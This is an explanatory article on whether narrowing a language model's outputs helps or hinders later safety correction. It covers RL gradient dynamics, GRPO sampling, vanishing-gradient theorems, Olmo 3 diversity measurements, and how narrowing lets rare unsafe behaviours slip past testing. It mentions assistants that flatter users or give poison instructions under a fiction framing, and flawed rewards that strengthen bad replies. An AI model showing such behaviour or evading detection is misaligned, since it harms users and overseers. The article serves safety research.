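# Does narrowing a language model's outputs make later safety correction easier or harder?

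## What a narrowed model is and how safety correction works

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. Multiplying the probabilities of a reply's tokens gives the probability of the whole reply. The probabilities of all possible replies to a prompt make up the model's *output distribution* for that prompt, and asking the same question a hundred times draws a hundred samples from it.

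Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues a prompt in many ways, some of them useless. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions and declines dangerous requests, and also makes its answers less varied. A *narrowed model* is one whose training has concentrated probability on a few kinds of response.

*Safety correction* is further training meant to replace an unwanted behaviour with a wanted one. It is the usual remedy when a developer discovers, for example, that an assistant flatters its users or explains how to make a poison if the request is framed as fiction. Researchers disagree about whether earlier narrowing helps or hinders this correction.

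### One prompt, three kinds of reply

A user might ask whether it is safe to double the dose of a medicine. The wanted reply explains the risk and sends the user to a pharmacist. A mildly bad reply offers vague reassurance, and a seriously bad one recommends doubling the dose. Each kind of reply can be worded in thousands of ways. A *mode* is a kind of reply that holds a distinct share of the model's output probability. The numbers below are invented, and the wanted reply scores 1, the mildly bad one 0.5 and the seriously bad one 0.

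| | Wanted | Mildly bad | Seriously bad | Entropy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before narrowing | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.30 bits | 0.113 |
| Narrowed onto the wanted reply | 97% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 0.20 bits | 0.008 |
| Narrowed onto the mildly bad reply | 2.9% | 97% | 0.1% | 0.20 bits | 0.007 |

*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is. Its formula is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the three kinds of reply, so it is zero if the model always gives the same kind and 1.58 bits if all three are equally likely. *Reward variance* measures how much the scores of a model's responses to one prompt differ. *Coverage* is the probability a model already gives to the responses that training is meant to produce, which here is the first column.

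Entropy does not measure how good a model's outputs are. The two narrowed models have exactly the same entropy, although one is almost fully corrected and the other is nearly always wrong.

No entry in the table is zero, because the last step of a language model's computation, the softmax, gives every token some positive probability. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) therefore defines the collapse of a mode as a concentration of probability elsewhere, not as literal removal. A reply with a probability of one in a thousand will probably not appear in a test of fifty samples, but it will appear about a thousand times in a million such conversations.

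### How training moves the probabilities

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) uses example responses from outside the model. Training raises the probability of each example, token by token, by minimising the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to response y after prompt x. The model generates nothing during this process, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, and the loss is largest for exactly those examples that the model currently finds improbable. A developer can therefore show the third model in the table a wanted reply it almost never writes. (How readily a network's behaviour changes under further training, its *plasticity*, is a separate matter.)

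*Reinforcement learning* (RL) starts from the model's own samples. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several responses to one prompt and a scorer gives each of them a reward. The scorer may be a second model trained on human preferences, or a program that checks the answer. Each response then receives an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

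Training makes responses with a positive advantage likelier and those with a negative one less likely. Now draw groups of eight from the model that has narrowed onto the mildly bad reply. In 78% of them all eight replies are mildly bad, all score 0.5, and every advantage is zero, so the group teaches nothing. For the model before narrowing, fewer than 2% of groups are uniform in this way. (A real reward model would score eight wordings slightly differently, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation would then magnify those differences, whether or not they have anything to do with safety.)

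Developers often add a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model π_ref. The best attainable distribution then has a simple form, which Lambert derives:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here r is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The new probability is the old one times a factor that grows with the reward. With β at 0.1, the probability of the wanted reply in the third row would rise from 2.9% to 82%. The optimum is therefore good even for a badly narrowed model, but narrowing may make it harder to reach, because RL has to estimate its updates from a finite number of samples.

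*Rejection sampling* is simpler. The model writes perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the best ones with the same loss as in SFT. For the model before narrowing, the best of ten responses is the wanted one practically every time. For the model stuck on the mildly bad reply, it is the wanted one about a quarter of the time. If training reproduced the selected replies perfectly, the average score would rise from 0.75 to 1 for the first model and from 0.51 to 0.63 for the second. The *response to selection* is how far the average moves after one round of favouring the better variants.

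Preference training uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), widens the gap between their probabilities, measured against the starting model. Both probabilities can fall, as long as the rejected response's falls further. Lambert describes the suspicion that the lost probability then moves to responses that appear nowhere in the data. That would be an unwanted side effect in a safety correction, but how much it matters in practice is unclear.

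The dispute over narrowing depends more on where the training material comes from than on the loss. RL can only select among responses the model has just written. The same is true of rejection sampling, except that some developers add other models' responses to the pool. SFT normally uses material from outside the model, and DPO can use either kind. The DPO pairs for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, included some of its own completions. For Olmo 3, a year later, the chosen responses came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from another Qwen model with 0.6 billion.

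Production recipes combine these methods. DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT on filtered reasoning samples from an earlier RL model, then RL, then SFT on about 800,000 examples (many of them the model's own best answers), then RL again. Developers of the leading commercial models use many rounds of training and keep the details private. A safety correction therefore usually acts on a model that earlier rounds have narrowed, and later rounds may undo it. A *rebound* is the return of earlier behaviour when a fine-tuned model is trained on something else.

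### Where the variety disappears

Olmo 3 is useful here because its developers published its training data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the end of each training stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 of these checkpoints, all with seven billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from arithmetic and coding to summaries, stories and contested questions of value. They drew 16 responses per prompt and measured diversity in four ways: the number of distinct word sequences, the average distance in meaning between responses, whether responses imply or contradict each other, and the Vendi score, which converts similarities in meaning into an effective number of different responses.

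The checkpoints belong to three training lines that start from the same base model. The Think line went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teacher models, then DPO, then RL. The Instruct line started from the Think model after SFT and went through a second round of fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, then its own DPO and RL. The RL-Zero models received only RL.

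The Think line lost 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning at SFT and almost nothing afterwards. The Instruct line was 38% below the base model after SFT, then lost another 23 points at DPO and 5 at RL. The two lines ended with 38% and 34% of the original diversity, or slightly under two effective responses in a set of sixteen. Both went through the same sequence of methods, but diversity fell at different stages depending on the data. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that data composition determines when and how sharply diversity falls, but perhaps not how low it ends up. The evidence comes from comparing existing models, not from an experiment that changed only the data, and the Instruct line inherits the Think line's weights.

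Fine-tuning the collapsed Think model on broader data restored a median of 40% of the diversity it had lost, so outside examples can at least partly reverse this kind of collapse. Making the Think models answer without first writing out their reasoning lowered accuracy on the harder tasks and, on the whole, did not restore diversity.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but RL does not always preserve this much. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the RL stage of the Instruct line removed 37% of the base model's diversity, more than any other single stage outside SFT. The RL-Zero models had also changed less in general, solving 50 to 61% of those problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

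Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct responses only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the decline remained, so most of it was genuine narrowing rather than the removal of mistakes. The figure was 57 to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one coding test and under 10% on another. Variety in wording is not a reliable measure of variety in meaning. In story writing, the Think model's variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

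One reason to expect data to matter so much is that SFT rewards a close fit to the examples, so a model trained on examples with few themes learns to write about few themes. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared stories beginning "Once upon a time" from base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, ranging from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. The stories became more varied with model size in the base models but less varied in the tuned ones, so experiments on small models may understate how narrow a large assistant is. In the paper's own SFT runs, training on more examples and fitting them more closely were both associated with lower diversity.

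### Lower entropy, fewer kinds of answer, smaller differences in reward

Researchers use "narrowing" and "collapse" for all of these, and they often occur together. They can also come apart.

Entropy is the easiest to log and the hardest to interpret. For a task with a right answer, Yu and colleagues split it exactly:

H(Y|x) = H(R|x) + p₊ H(Y|R=1, x) + p₋ H(Y|R=0, x)

Y is the response, R records success (1) or failure (0), and p₊ and p₋ are their probabilities. The first term is uncertainty about whether the model will succeed; the other two are the variety among successes and among failures. Valid solutions can differ in strategy or only in wording. A fall in total entropy can therefore mean fewer errors, fewer strategies or just more uniform phrasing. When Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with six versions of RL, ranking the versions by accuracy gave a different order from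 ranking them by entropy. With one version, entropy fell almost to zero early in training, but the smaller model still solved 61% of the problems in a standard mathematics test and the larger model solved 71%. They ran each version only once per model, so small differences mean little.

The number of kinds of answer a model gives is closer to what matters for behaviour than its uncertainty over single tokens. A model can be uncertain about phrasing at every step and still reach the same answer. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) therefore measures variety in answers separately, by grouping 32 responses by their final answer and computing the entropy over the groups. A model that gives fewer kinds of answer does not necessarily give better ones. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) used a similar measurement with 256 responses per question and found that answer entropy fell after RL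 at every level of difficulty. On the harder questions the models often converged on wrong answers, which is a real example of the third row of the table.

RL learns from differences in reward between a model's replies, and a theorem links the variance of those rewards to how fast RL can proceed. A model that splits evenly between two mildly bad replies with the same score has two modes and one bit of entropy, but its reward variance is zero, so RL has no basis for favoring either reply. If it splits evenly between the wanted reply and the seriously bad one, the entropy is the same but the variance is 0.25, the maximum for scores between 0 and 1. In one run by Yu and colleagues, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and stayed near zero. The responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and almost none contained a final answer. Because nearly every sample failed, rewards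 rarely differed, and most updates carried no reward signal that could have helped the model recover.

### The two arguments

The argument that narrowing makes correction harder is that training on a model's own outputs can only strengthen replies the model still produces. Later RL or rejection sampling will seldom sample the replies that narrowing has made rare, so a developer who narrows a model early reduces the variation that later corrections need.

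The opposing argument is that narrowing a model onto good behaviour removes unwanted behaviours, so there are fewer problems to correct and they are less varied. If narrowing has also made a wanted reply rare, developers can write that reply themselves and train the model on it with SFT, which does not need the model to produce it first.

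## The case that narrowing makes correction harder

RL can only select among a model's own replies, just as a plant breeder can only choose among the plants in the field. Each round of breeding makes the next generation more alike, and progress slows when the useful differences run out. The case against narrowing is that the same thing happens in RL. The comparison is close, because an equation from population genetics exactly describes one idealised form of RL.

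### Variation and the response to selection

Suppose the maize in a field is 200 cm tall on average, and the breeder takes seed only from plants that average 220 cm. If their offspring average 206 cm, the field has kept 6 of the 20 cm. Geneticists write this as the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population, here 20 cm. R, the response to selection, is 6 cm. The heritability h² is the share of the difference that passes to the offspring, here 0.3. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* defines heritability as the additive genetic variance divided by the total variance of the trait, where "additive" refers to genes whose effects add up. Houchmandzadeh (2013) points out in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* that the equation relies on a normal distribution of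 the parents' genotypes, which nobody can observe directly.

Variation affects both S and h² in the equation. If every plant is between 199 and 201 cm tall, S can be at most about 1 cm, however strict the breeder is. If the plants are genetically identical and differ only because of the soil, h² is zero and the offspring gain nothing. Rejection sampling works in a similar way. In the best-of-ten example, S was 0.25 for the model before narrowing and less than half that for the model narrowed to the mildly bad reply. The assumption that training reproduces the selected replies perfectly is equivalent to setting h² to 1.

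In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed a more general law, the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which equates the rate at which fitness rises with the genetic variance in fitness. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) explains why this is usually false for the average fitness of a population. Average fitness can change because fitter types become more common, or because the fitness of each type changes, for example when a growing population runs short of food. Only the first kind of change equals the variance. Price, Ewens and Edwards argued that Fisher had meant only this kind, and Ewens concluded that biologists can then learn much less from the theorem than Fisher claimed.

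*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) shows that if generations don't overlap and offspring are exact copies of their parents, average fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness, until only the fittest of the initial types remains. This result no longer holds with appreciable mutation, because most mutations lower fitness, but mutation also supplies types that selection alone could never have produced.

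Breeders do reach this ceiling, which they call a selection limit. Experimenters who selected mice for large litters, or fruit flies for bristle number, saw gains for some generations and then none, even though they kept selecting. The obvious explanation is that every animal in the line now carries the favoured gene variants. In one case, two lines of mice had stopped responding to selection for large nests, but nest size increased again after the experimenters crossed the lines and kept selecting.

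A plateau can also have causes other than a loss of variation. A gene variant may improve the selected trait but reduce fertility, or the best animals may carry two different variants of a gene, so that not all their offspring inherit both. *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* describes maize lines selected for late flowering. The lines responded strongly at first, but all except two almost stopped responding after the sixth generation. Yet every family showed significant heritable variation in at least one generation. A plateau alone therefore does not prove that variation has run out, whether in a breeding population or in a safety-training run that has stopped improving.

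### The same equation in reinforcement learning

To carry the argument over to a language model, treat each kind of reply as a type, its probability pᵢ as its share of the population and its reward rᵢ as its fitness. If each type grows at a rate equal to its reward, the total grows at the average rate r̄, and the share of type i changes by the difference:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ = Σ pⱼrⱼ

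Biologists call this the replicator equation. The speed at which the average reward rises follows directly:

dr̄/dt = Σ rᵢ dpᵢ/dt = Σ pᵢrᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) = Σ pᵢrᵢ² − r̄² = Var(r)

So the average reward rises at a rate equal to the reward variance. The derivation needs the rewards to stay constant, which is the condition that causes so much trouble in biology. RL with a frozen reward model meets it, because a reply to a given prompt gets the same score whether the model writes it often or rarely. In that respect Fisher's theorem fits RL better than it fits most living populations. (A penalty for moving away from the starting model breaks the condition, since the penalty on a reply grows as the reply becomes more probable.)

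Whether RL follows the replicator equation depends on how it measures the size of a step. The softmax turns scores called logits into probabilities. Ordinary gradient ascent moves the logits in the direction that raises the average reward fastest for a given change in the logits. *Natural policy gradient* instead uses the direction that raises it fastest for a given change in the output probabilities. In a model with one logit per option, the natural gradient raises each logit in proportion to that option's reward, and the probabilities then follow the replicator equation exactly. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) gives the short derivation.

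In the medicine example, this means the average reward would at first rise about fifteen times as fast for the model before narrowing as for the model stuck on the mildly bad reply. Low variance is only a problem if the average reward is poor. The model narrowed onto the wanted reply has equally low variance and would also improve slowly, but it has almost nothing left to improve.

The model stays stuck even if the reward changes. Baez proves a second version of Fisher's theorem that holds even when fitnesses vary. In this version, the variance in fitness equals the square of the speed at which the whole distribution moves, measured with the same metric that natural gradient uses for its steps. So under natural gradient, a model whose replies all score about the same will hardly change in any direction.

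### How long a rare behaviour takes to recover

Now suppose there are only two behaviours. The unwanted one earns 0, the wanted one earns 1, and the model shows the wanted one with probability p. The average reward is p and the variance is p(1 − p), so natural gradient gives

dp/dt = p(1 − p)

In the solution, ln(p/(1 − p)) increases by 1 per unit of time, so getting from p to one half takes ln((1 − p)/p), or roughly ln(1/p) if p is small. A rare behaviour grows roughly exponentially, with each doubling taking about the same time.

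Ordinary gradient ascent is much slower. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) work with the formula for the gradient of the average reward with respect to the logit of option i, which is pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). The factor pᵢ means that an option's logit receives a push in proportion to how probable the option already is. In the two-behaviour case the logit of the wanted behaviour rises at rate p(1 − p) and the other falls at the same rate. The gap between them grows at 2p(1 − p), and the probability changes by p(1 − p) times that:

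dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²

Integrating from p up to one half gives a time of

½[1/p − 1/(1 − p)] + ln((1 − p)/p)

When p is small, the 1/p term dominates, so recovery time under the ordinary gradient is roughly proportional to 1/p. If narrowing has reduced the wanted behaviour from 20% to 0.1%, recovery takes about 155 times as long as it would have from 20% under the ordinary gradient, and about 5 times as long under the natural gradient.

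The delay matters most when developers change their minds about what they want, as a small game illustrates. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019), a learner played matching pennies, where it won a round if its coin showed the same side as its opponent's. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner could see the payoff of every action, so it did not have to explore. With ordinary softmax gradient, the learner learned to play heads and then switched slowly, because tails had become improbable. Its shortfall compared with always playing tails grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Adding a third action that always lost made the shortfall grow in direct proportion to the number of rounds. With Hedge, an algorithm closely related to the replicator equation, the shortfall stayed nearly constant.

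A safety correction often has the same structure. An earlier reward may have favoured brief reassurance, so training made careful warnings rare. When the developer later decides that the warnings were right, retraining has to start from whatever probability they still have.

With three or more kinds of reply, an ordinary gradient step can even make the best reply rarer. For example, a model might give the wanted reply 1% of the time, the mildly bad one 70% and the seriously bad one 29%, scored 1, 0.5 and 0 as before. The wanted reply scores far above the average reward of 0.36, but its logit rises at a rate of only 0.01 × 0.64 = 0.0064. The logit of the mildly bad reply rises at 0.7 × 0.14 = 0.098, about fifteen times as fast. Since probabilities must sum to one, the mildly bad reply becomes more common and the other two become rarer. A natural gradient step would have made the wanted reply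 more common.

Mei and colleagues prove that ordinary policy gradient training eventually reaches the best option. After t steps, the shortfall in reward is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best option has at any time during training, so the guarantee is weak if c is small. In their example, three options are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When these started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, training quickly approached the best option. When the best option instead started at 1% and the second-best at 5%, training went very differently.

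Ordinary gradient training also narrows a model's outputs more than the reward requires. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when two options earn the same top reward, training steadily increases the lead of the one that started out more probable. A developer may therefore lose a style of reply that is equally good by the current standard and that a later standard would prefer.

### What sampling adds to the cost

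These calculations assume an exact gradient, which accounts for every possible reply. In practice, RL training uses only sampled replies. A behaviour with probability p appears on average once every 1/p samples, and until it does, training provides no information about its reward. Natural gradient therefore loses its log(1/p) advantage at the stage where it would help most. When the rare reply does appear, natural gradient takes a very large step that compensates for the wait, so progress is correct on average but erratic. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes sampled natural gradient as the replicator equation with random noise and a small correction that depends on the square of the learning rate.

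Sampling can also lock training into an option it happened to draw early. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) considers the case where training draws the same option every time. Under natural gradient, the combined probability of all the other options then shrinks exponentially. These shrinking chances add up to a finite total, so a better option may never appear again. Under ordinary softmax gradient, the probability shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, so the chances add up without limit and the better option will appear eventually. Natural gradient is therefore fast partly because it commits quickly to whatever it has sampled. However, this analysis uses raw positive rewards, whereas under GRPO a group of identical rewards gives no learning signal.

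GRPO has its own difficulty with rare behaviour, because a group of samples with no wanted reply provides no training signal. In the two-behaviour case, the chance that a group of eight contains none is (1 − p)⁸, where p is the probability of a wanted reply.

| Starting probability of the wanted behaviour | Time to reach 50%, natural gradient | Time to reach 50%, ordinary gradient | Groups of eight without a wanted reply | Average number of groups until one contains it |
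|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 17% | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 54 | 92% | 13 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 506 | 99% | 125 |

(The times assume exact gradients and count steps multiplied by the learning rate. They are comparable down a column but not across the two.)

When a wanted reply has probability p = 0.001, the developer has to sample about a thousand replies to see one. If it appears in a group with seven failures, subtracting the group's average reward gives it an advantage of 0.875. Dividing by the standard deviation as well raises this to √7, or about 2.6, which makes the update about three times as strong. But these updates still occur at a rate proportional to p, so the time to recover remains of order 1/p. Larger groups help only as far as the developer is willing to sample more replies. With 64 samples per group, 47% of groups contain a wanted reply at p = 0.01, but only 6% do at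 p = 0.001.

### The vanishing gradient

The two-behaviour model gives each behaviour its own logit, and no language model works like that. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a related theorem for models that write text token by token. Let V(x) be the average reward on a prompt x. Then

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · STD(x)^(2/3)

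The left side is the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the average reward responds to small changes in the model's weights. On the right, STD(x) is the standard deviation of the rewards for prompt x, L is the length of the output in tokens, and γ measures how sensitive the logits are to the weights. The average reward does not appear on the right, so the gradient must be tiny when the model's replies all score about the same, even if they score badly.

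The proof divides replies by whether their reward lies within some distance c of the average. Replies within that distance contribute at most 2Lγc, because making one of them more likely means making others with nearly the same reward less likely. Replies outside it could each have a large effect, but Chebyshev's inequality limits their total probability to STD²/c², and therefore their contribution to 4Lγ·STD²/c². Setting c = STD^(2/3) and adding the two limits gives the bound.

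The theorem gives only an upper limit, so the real gradient can be far smaller. In the two-behaviour case with p = 0.001, STD^(2/3) is about 0.1, while the gradient with respect to the two logits is 0.0014. In the medicine example, narrowing onto the mildly bad reply lowers the limit by a factor of only 2.5, if L and γ stay the same.

The result also holds for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm, at the start of each iteration. Optimisers that rescale the gradient do not remove the problem, because they rescale the gradient for a whole batch of prompts at once, and almost all of that gradient still comes from the prompts with varied rewards.

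Razin and colleagues expect trouble when a task's text looks unlike the pretraining data, and when training tries to reverse an existing behaviour of the model, as a safety correction usually does. In both situations, the model may give appreciable probability only to replies with the same poor reward.

They also checked that the problem does not come only from unlucky sampling, using small image and text classifiers with so few possible labels that they could compute the exact gradient. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several randomly chosen labels per example, then used RL to reward a single label. RL worked well if that label was among the earlier ones. Otherwise, it failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time even with the exact gradient, although supervised training on the same labels succeeded quickly. For a simplified linear model, they proved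 that the time RL needs grows at least as fast as 1/STD², which for a rare behaviour is again of order 1/p.

Their tests on language models are now mostly of historical interest, because they used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are tiny by current standards. They drew ten replies to each prompt in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, and measured the mean and spread of the rewards. Three datasets contained many prompts with a low mean reward and almost no spread: NarrativeQA (questions about stories), ToTTo (descriptions of tables) and CommonGen (sentences built from given words). On NarrativeQA and ToTTo, rewards tended to change less under RL for prompts with less spread, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.46, compared with 0.05 and 0.16 under supervised training. Across the benchmark, RL did worse relative to supervised training on datasets with more of these low-reward, low-spread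 prompts.

On NarrativeQA, three usual ways of encouraging variety each led to a lower training reward than the default settings: a higher learning rate, a higher sampling temperature (which makes the choice of tokens more random) and an entropy bonus. Random variation in wording seldom produces a correct answer. Only a preliminary round of SFT raised the reward substantially.

This is good evidence that RL struggles where rewards do not vary, but it is not evidence about narrowing. Rewards on the GRUE prompts lacked variation because the pretrained models often continued the text instead of doing the task. Razin and colleagues thought that language models seldom come close to producing a single fixed output, though the Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues measured are nearer to that extreme. The theorem does not require a single fixed output, since many differently worded replies can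 all earn the same reward.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the result from a single step to a whole training run. They proved that a small initial gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins, because the higher derivatives are small as well. As the initial reward variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as that variance to the power −1/3. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but experiments on models of up to eight billion parameters, trained with GRPO and similar sampling methods, fitted the theory.

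An accurate scorer is not enough, because a reward model can rank every pair of replies correctly and still give nearly equal scores to all the replies the language model is likely to write. The same reward model can also give scores that vary widely across one language model's replies but only slightly across another's. A safety scorer that worked well on last year's assistant may therefore do little to correct a narrower successor, even if nothing is wrong with the scorer.

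Developers could also try a reward that separates the model's replies more clearly. In some of the experiments, training on an imperfect reward model gave better results than training on the true reward because the imperfect one did this. In the medicine example, a scorer that gives 0.5 to every mildly bad reply doesn't steer RL toward any of them, but scoring replies that mention the leaflet slightly higher would let RL approach the wanted reply gradually. This only works if the developer knows which features lead toward the wanted reply, because a scorer that rewards the wrong features will train those instead.

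### Where the analogy is loose

If a breeding line loses a gene variant, the variant is gone until a mutation or a cross brings it back. A language model is a single set of weights rather than a population, and it never loses a reply completely. The weights may still contain most of what is needed to produce it. The limit on selection is therefore how much sampling it takes to find the reply. At one in a thousand, this is a lot of sampling but still feasible, while at one in a billion RL would in practice never sample the reply.

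The mathematics also treats each prompt in isolation, which is probably the argument's biggest weakness. One network answers all prompts, so training on one changes its answers to others. The 2023 theorem limits how much training on a prompt can correct the answers to that prompt, but not how much training on other prompts can correct them. Suppose a model hardly ever warns users against doubling their dose of a sleeping pill, but often does so for heart medicine. Its answers about heart medicine vary enough for RL to reinforce the warnings, and the habit of warning may spread to sleeping pills.

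Training a model on some prompts can also harm its answers to others. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma 3 model to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob, about equally often. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. The questions were otherwise identical. They then applied RL only to questions labelled A. This mainly changed which character the model expressed, and it came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A but fell from 40% to zero on questions labelled B.

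A second experiment in the same paper is closer to repeated correction. The researchers trained a model to mix three characters, which answered questions dated up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. The characters started with shares of 80%, 15% and 5%. After RL on questions from 2025 and then 2026, the third character's share had risen from 5% to 96%, so a small starting share did not prevent a character from becoming dominant. Accuracy on questions dated 2027 stayed at zero. No character in the mixture answered them, and training on earlier years did not create one that did. The researchers deliberately built these characters into the model, and a naturally trained model may not divide so neatly into fixed patterns of behaviour.

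New variation also comes from a different source in language models than in breeding. Harris, writing about AI systems that design their own successors, contrasts the small random mutations of DNA with the directed changes possible in software. Human developers can make directed changes too. A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation or cross in another line, whereas a developer who knows what the missing reply should look like can write it and train the model on it with SFT. But developers often use RL because they can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can write examples of it, and then they depend on what the model still produces.

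## The case that narrowing makes correction easier

RL can only strengthen replies that a model produces, good or bad. Narrowing a model to safe behaviour removes variation that a later correction might have used, but it also removes unsafe replies that later training might have strengthened.

### Fewer incidents, but harder to find

Suppose an assistant has twenty unwanted behaviours, and each appears in 1 of every 10,000 responses. Together they appear 2 times in every 1,000 responses. If narrowing makes each behaviour a hundred times rarer, the total falls to 2 in every 100,000.

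Narrowing also makes the behaviours harder to find. If a behaviour appears in each sample with probability p, the probability of seeing it at least once in n test samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows the results for a test of 10,000 samples.

| | Before narrowing | After narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of each behaviour | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Incidents in ten million responses | 20,000 | 200 |
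| Chance that the test reveals a given behaviour | 63% | 1% |
| Average number of behaviours the test reveals | 12.6 of 20 | 0.2 of 20 |
| Chance that the test reveals nothing at all | practically zero | 82% |

Suppose the developer now repairs every behaviour the test reveals, completely and without side effects. The model before narrowing still has about seven behaviours that the test missed, and it causes 0.74 incidents per 1,000 responses. The narrowed model causes 0.02, even though the test probably found nothing in it to repair. In this example, narrowing prevents far more harm than testing and repair do, but it leaves the developer unaware of nearly everything that is wrong with the model. It is better still to test and repair the varied model first and then narrow it. That leaves about 0.007 incidents per 1,000 responses, compared with 0.02 if the developer narrows first.

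A test of a million samples would bring the chance of finding each behaviour back to 63%, but somebody has to judge the samples. Suppose a classifier catches every real incident and wrongly flags 1 harmless response in 1,000. It would flag about 20 real incidents and 10 harmless responses in 10,000 samples from the varied model, compared with about 20 real incidents and 1,000 harmless responses in a million samples from the narrowed model.

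The example assumes that narrowing reduces all twenty behaviours equally. It could make nineteen of them rarer and the last one more common, if the training data reinforced it. An average rate is also a poor guide to how often a behaviour appears when a user tries to produce it. "One in a million" may mean that a behaviour turns up at random in any conversation, or that one unusual request produces it nearly every time. Developers therefore also do red-teaming, a search for prompts that make the model misbehave.

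### Reproducing a fault and checking the repair

Even when a model has narrowed onto a fault, the fault is easier to diagnose because it appears in the same way nearly every time. Suppose an assistant wrongly reassures users in 97% of its answers to a question. A developer can delete one phrase of the question at a time, sample one answer to each version, and see fairly reliably which phrase triggers the reassurance. If the fault appeared in only 1% of answers, one good answer to a shortened question would be almost no evidence that the deleted phrase was the trigger, because 99% of answers to the full question were already good.

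Checking a repair also takes fewer answers after narrowing. To have an 80% chance of detecting that retraining has halved a 1% failure rate, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 4,700 answers from the old model and another 4,700 from the new one. Detecting the same halving of a 97% failure rate takes about ten answers from each.

Developers can make any model's outputs repeatable by fixing the random numbers that the software uses to draw tokens. This reproduces a rare failure exactly, but it is little help in checking a repair, because after retraining the same random numbers can produce a different answer whether or not the fault is gone.

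This part of the case rests on arithmetic rather than experiments, and it only covers repeated answers to the same prompt. A model can give the same answer to one wording a hundred times and still answer a paraphrase quite differently. The model that Barzdukas and colleagues turned into Alice was very consistent, but anyone who tested it only on questions labelled A would have found nothing wrong.

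### What a flawed reward can strengthen

Reward models make mistakes, and narrowing can slow later RL from reinforcing them. Suppose that, in the medicine example, a new reward model wrongly scores the seriously bad reply one point above all the others. Before narrowing, that reply has a probability of 10%, so 57% of groups of eight contain it and RL soon begins to reinforce it. After narrowing onto the wanted reply, its probability is 0.1%, and fewer than 1% of groups contain it. By the equations for two behaviours, the bad reply then takes about 76 times as long to reach 50% under the ordinary gradient as it would have without narrowing, and 3 times as long under the natural gradient. A short training run might end before the bad reply has spread, and in a longer one the developer has more time to notice the flaw.

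This protection also blocks deliberate repairs if the developer uses RL, which barely moves the logit of a rare reply. But SFT on a written example of that reply pushes its logit by 1 − p, which is close to the maximum when the reply's probability p is small. Narrowing therefore slows training on a flawed reward much more than it slows training on examples. If most harmful training comes from flawed rewards and most repairs come from written examples, this difference favours the developer.

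Narrowing does not protect against bad examples, and it protects only partly against bad rewards. A reward that gives partial credit can lead RL toward a rare bad reply one small step at a time. A flawed reward can also do damage through the replies that remain after narrowing, without the model ever producing a seriously bad one. For instance, a reward for brevity could gradually strip the explanation out of the wanted reply.

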